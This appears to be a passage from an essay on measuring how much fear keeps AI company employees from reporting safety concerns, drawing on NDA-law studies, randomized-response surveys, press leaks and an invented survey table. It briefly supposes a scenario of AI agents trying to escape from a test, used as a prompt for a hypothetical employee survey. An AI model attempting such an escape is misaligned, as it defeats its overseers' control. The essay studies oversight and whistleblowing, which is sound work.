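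The real estimate was also about 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating, for an industry in which 60% of workers had signed. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, from a low base of about 2% of reviews. The section for a company's drawbacks got about 8% longer, while the section for its good points didn't change. The final version appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026 with slightly larger effects of about 6% for ratings and 24% for harassment, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

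The best evidence that fear was involved is that negative reviewers became less likely to hide their job titles. Before the laws, 16% of them did so, and afterwards that share fell by 23%. Reduced fear would explain this change. Worse workplaces could explain the fall in ratings, but they would give reviewers no reason to make themselves easier to identify.

The study also looked at official complaints, which are closer to whistleblowing. Sexual harassment complaints to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%. If the NDA laws caused the whole increase, about one in five complaints made under the new laws (26 of every 126) would not have been made under the old ones. This estimate is rough because the complaint data had no breakdown by industry, so Sockin and colleagues could compare only states, and because women's complaints had already risen in the year before the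 laws, during the #MeToo movement.

Complaints that led to workplace safety inspections rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and workers had new things to complain about during the pandemic. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, compared facilities across states and did find a significant increase in inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

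These laws mostly stopped companies from using clauses that many courts wouldn't have enforced anyway. They still made a difference, and *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, helps explain why. Specialists whom GAO interviewed said that a broad NDA can deter employees even when it is unenforceable. The review data add an estimate of the effect's size, which interviews can't provide. Sockin and colleagues also attribute 20–30% of their main effects to news coverage of NDAs, so publicity about a right may matter, and an unpublicized change in the law might achieve less.

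How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Calling a manager a bully in a review takes less courage than telling the state that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the reviewer is usually sure of what happened. An AI engineer also has more equity to lose than a shop assistant. I expect contract clauses to explain a smaller share of her silence, and equity and career prospects to explain a larger one.

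If Congress passes S.1792, researchers may get a cleaner test for AI. The law would change a lot for staff in states that protect only reports of lawbreaking, and much less for staff in New York, which already protects reports of danger. Researchers could compare how willingness to report changes in the two groups, but they would need a survey of both from before the law passes, and none is publicly known.

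### Experiments on reporting

In a natural experiment, researchers depend on the changes legislators make. In a designed experiment, they choose the change themselves and assign people to it at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The experiments on rewards that Beri and Baker reviewed used this method. No such experiment on AI company staff is publicly known.

The most useful model comes from a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone about harassment by their managers and randomly varied how the survey protected them. In one version, the computer recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker said, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. With this protection, reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled,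 from below 2%. Removing information about workers' teams made no significant difference.

The researchers can still recover the true rate. If the computer turns a share g of the "no" answers into "yes", then:

True rate = (recorded rate − g) / (1 − g)

With g at 20%, a recorded rate of 28% means that 10% of workers really said yes (0.08 / 0.8). The method makes the estimate less precise. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error on that 10% would be about 3 points. If the true rate were 2.5%, the margin would be larger than the estimate.

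An AI company, or someone its staff trusted, could run a simpler experiment to measure how much the fear of losing a job or shares discourages reporting. It would give 400 employees the same story about AI agents trying to escape from a test, and tell a random half of them that the person who reports it is certain to keep her job and shares. If 65% of the employees given that guarantee said they would report, compared with 45% of the rest, the fear would account for about 20 percentage points, give or take 10. Employees may overstate their willingness to report, though, because answering a hypothetical question carries no risk.

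### Concerns that go to journalists

A fourth method measures the share of known concerns that reach the public anonymously through the press. If staff trusted official channels, few should need to talk to reporters anonymously, so this share might indicate how many people are afraid to use those channels.

AIWI's collection of 16 anonymous and 6 named cases provides a numerator for the share of concerns that went to the press, but the denominator is unknown because nobody has published the number of official reports. If the attorney general's first summary showed 4 official reports, the 16 anonymous cases would make up 80% of 20 concerns. Adding 60 undisclosed internal reports would lower that share to 20%.

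Insiders may also go to the press because they lack an adequate official channel, rather than because they fear using one. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes insiders who disclosed in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They had hardly any official channel to use, since SB 53 wasn't in force yet and rushing a test was probably legal. AIWI concludes that in each case it describes, internal channels didn't exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem.

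An employee's choice to stay anonymous is better evidence of fear than the choice to go to a journalist. Even so, more leaks can mean that staff have become less afraid. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs, the affected companies received significantly more press coverage, and more negative coverage, with the largest increase in articles about legal issues and corporate responsibility. I would worry more about a year in which no AI employee talked to a reporter than about a year with 16 cases.

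### Signs from 2025 and 2026

When AIWI launched its campaign for published whistleblowing policies in July 2025, it quoted two insiders. One didn't know much about the company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. The other expected that using the official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Two quotations chosen by an advocacy group can't show how common these views are. But counts of retaliation cases would miss the kind of consequences the second insider expected. An employee is unlikely to sue because interesting projects went to someone else, but colleagues who notice may learn to keep quiet.

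OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to search staff messages and documents for the source of leaks, which could make people afraid in a different way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the account comes from one person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

As described, the search starts from the text of a published article. If an employee writes to the attorney general and the office keeps her report confidential, the security team has no article to search with. The tool should therefore make the official channel look safer than the press to someone who thinks it through, but most frightened people won't. They will hear that the company can search everybody's messages, and GAO's specialists did warn that an employer who monitors communications may find evidence of a disclosure.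 The tool's effect on willingness to report depends on what staff believe about it, which only a survey could measure.

AI company employees clearly still leak information. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on staff doubts about releasing the two companies' strongest models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

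This is evidence that q is high if a belief that a model is too dangerous to release counts as a reportable concern, but often it won't. If the company agrees and doesn't release the model, it has addressed the employee's concern, but if it uses the model internally and the danger could be catastrophic, SB 53 may let her report it. The article gives almost no evidence about p, because Mills doesn't report whether anyone used a formal channel. The debates were open enough for two dozen people to describe them.

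Other evidence also suggests that employees are not generally silent. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition on the pace of AI development. But expressing an opinion about the industry that hundreds of colleagues share is much safer than disclosing a fact that only six people know. Someone could sign the petition and still decide not to mention the logs. The dismissals of autumn 2026 could have widened the gap between employees' willingness to voice opinions and their willingness to disclose facts, but nobody can check this without a survey from the summer before.

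### Who answers a survey

Any survey of AI staff has to verify that respondents work where they say they do without learning who they are. AIWI relies on how it recruits people, on small factual questions that only an insider could answer, and on checks for contradictory or suspicious answers. It promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be innocent, for example if the metadata are only timings that can't identify anyone. But employees who are nervous about being identified, especially security engineers, are likely to read the whole privacy notice and notice the contradiction.

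A neutral body could verify employment separately from the survey. It would check each employee's staff pass, let them draw a sealed one-time code from a box, and record only that they had drawn one. The employee would then enter the code in the survey at home. The people running the survey could tell that the code was genuine but not whose it was. The company would have to cooperate, or at least not object, and one AI company has already sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's transparency campaign.

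Fear can also keep people from answering honestly once they have logged in. A survey can check for this with the Bangladeshi method, by asking half of the respondents plainly whether they have had a serious concern and mixing random complaints into the answers of the other half. If 10% say yes in the first group and an estimated 16% in the second, more than a third of the people with concerns are hiding them when asked plainly.

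Interviews by outside auditors might reach some of those people. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with senior management, though it also lists self-censorship as a risk. A reviewer paid by the company could count unreported warnings by recording how many of the concerns employees raised were new to the company.

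### A survey that separates q from p

Imagine an AI company with 3,000 employees, of whom 1,200 answer these questions. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. In the past year, did you learn of anything at work that you believed broke the law or the safety framework, or seriously endangered the public? | 120 of 1,200 say yes |
| 2. Did you report it to someone with the power to act, inside or outside the company? | 48 of the 120 say yes |
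| 3. If not, would you have reported it if you had been certain that nobody would punish you? | 30 of the other 72 say yes |
| 4. If still not, would you have done so if you had also been certain that someone competent would look into it? | 12 of the remaining 42 say yes |
| 5. If still not, why? | 14 say the problem was fixed or explained, 9 doubted their own reading, 4 didn't want to hurt colleagues, 3 thought the information should stay secret |

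Of the 1,200 people who answered, 120 had a concern (q = 10%), and 48 of those raised it (p = 40%). Another 30, a quarter of those with a concern, met the test for chilling in question 3. Without fear, p would have been 65%, and with a competent recipient as well, it would have been 75%. The last 30 people would have stayed silent anyway, most of them for decent reasons, so 100% would be the wrong target for a company to set for p.

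The 25% estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the margin is much larger for a small team. If 10 people on the safety team had a concern and 3 of them were deterred from raising it, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and publishing the result might reveal who they were. Answers to question 3 are also biased, since people can easily remember themselves as braver than they were. No questionnaire can establish that the 30 missing warnings were correct, and some would have turned out to be based on misread logs.

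The 1,800 people who didn't answer are a bigger problem than any of this, but the company can learn something about them from its own records. Suppose the records show that 60 people made reports of this kind during the year. If 48 of them answered the survey, only 12 came from the much larger group that didn't answer.

There are two ways to explain that. Non-respondents may report concerns as readily as respondents do (p = 40%) but have fewer of them, in which case 30 had a concern and 18 of those kept quiet. Or they may have concerns as often as respondents do (q = 10%) but hardly ever report them, in which case 180 had a concern and 168 of those kept quiet. Adding the 72 respondents who kept quiet brings the company's total to either 90 or 240, and the survey so far is consistent with both.

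Surveying 200 randomly chosen non-respondents would distinguish the two explanations better than recruiting more volunteers, who would probably resemble the earlier ones. Researchers would need to work hard to get an answer from each person, using paid time, a trusted interviewer and a sealed code. About 3 of the 200 would have had a concern under the first explanation, compared with about 20 under the second.
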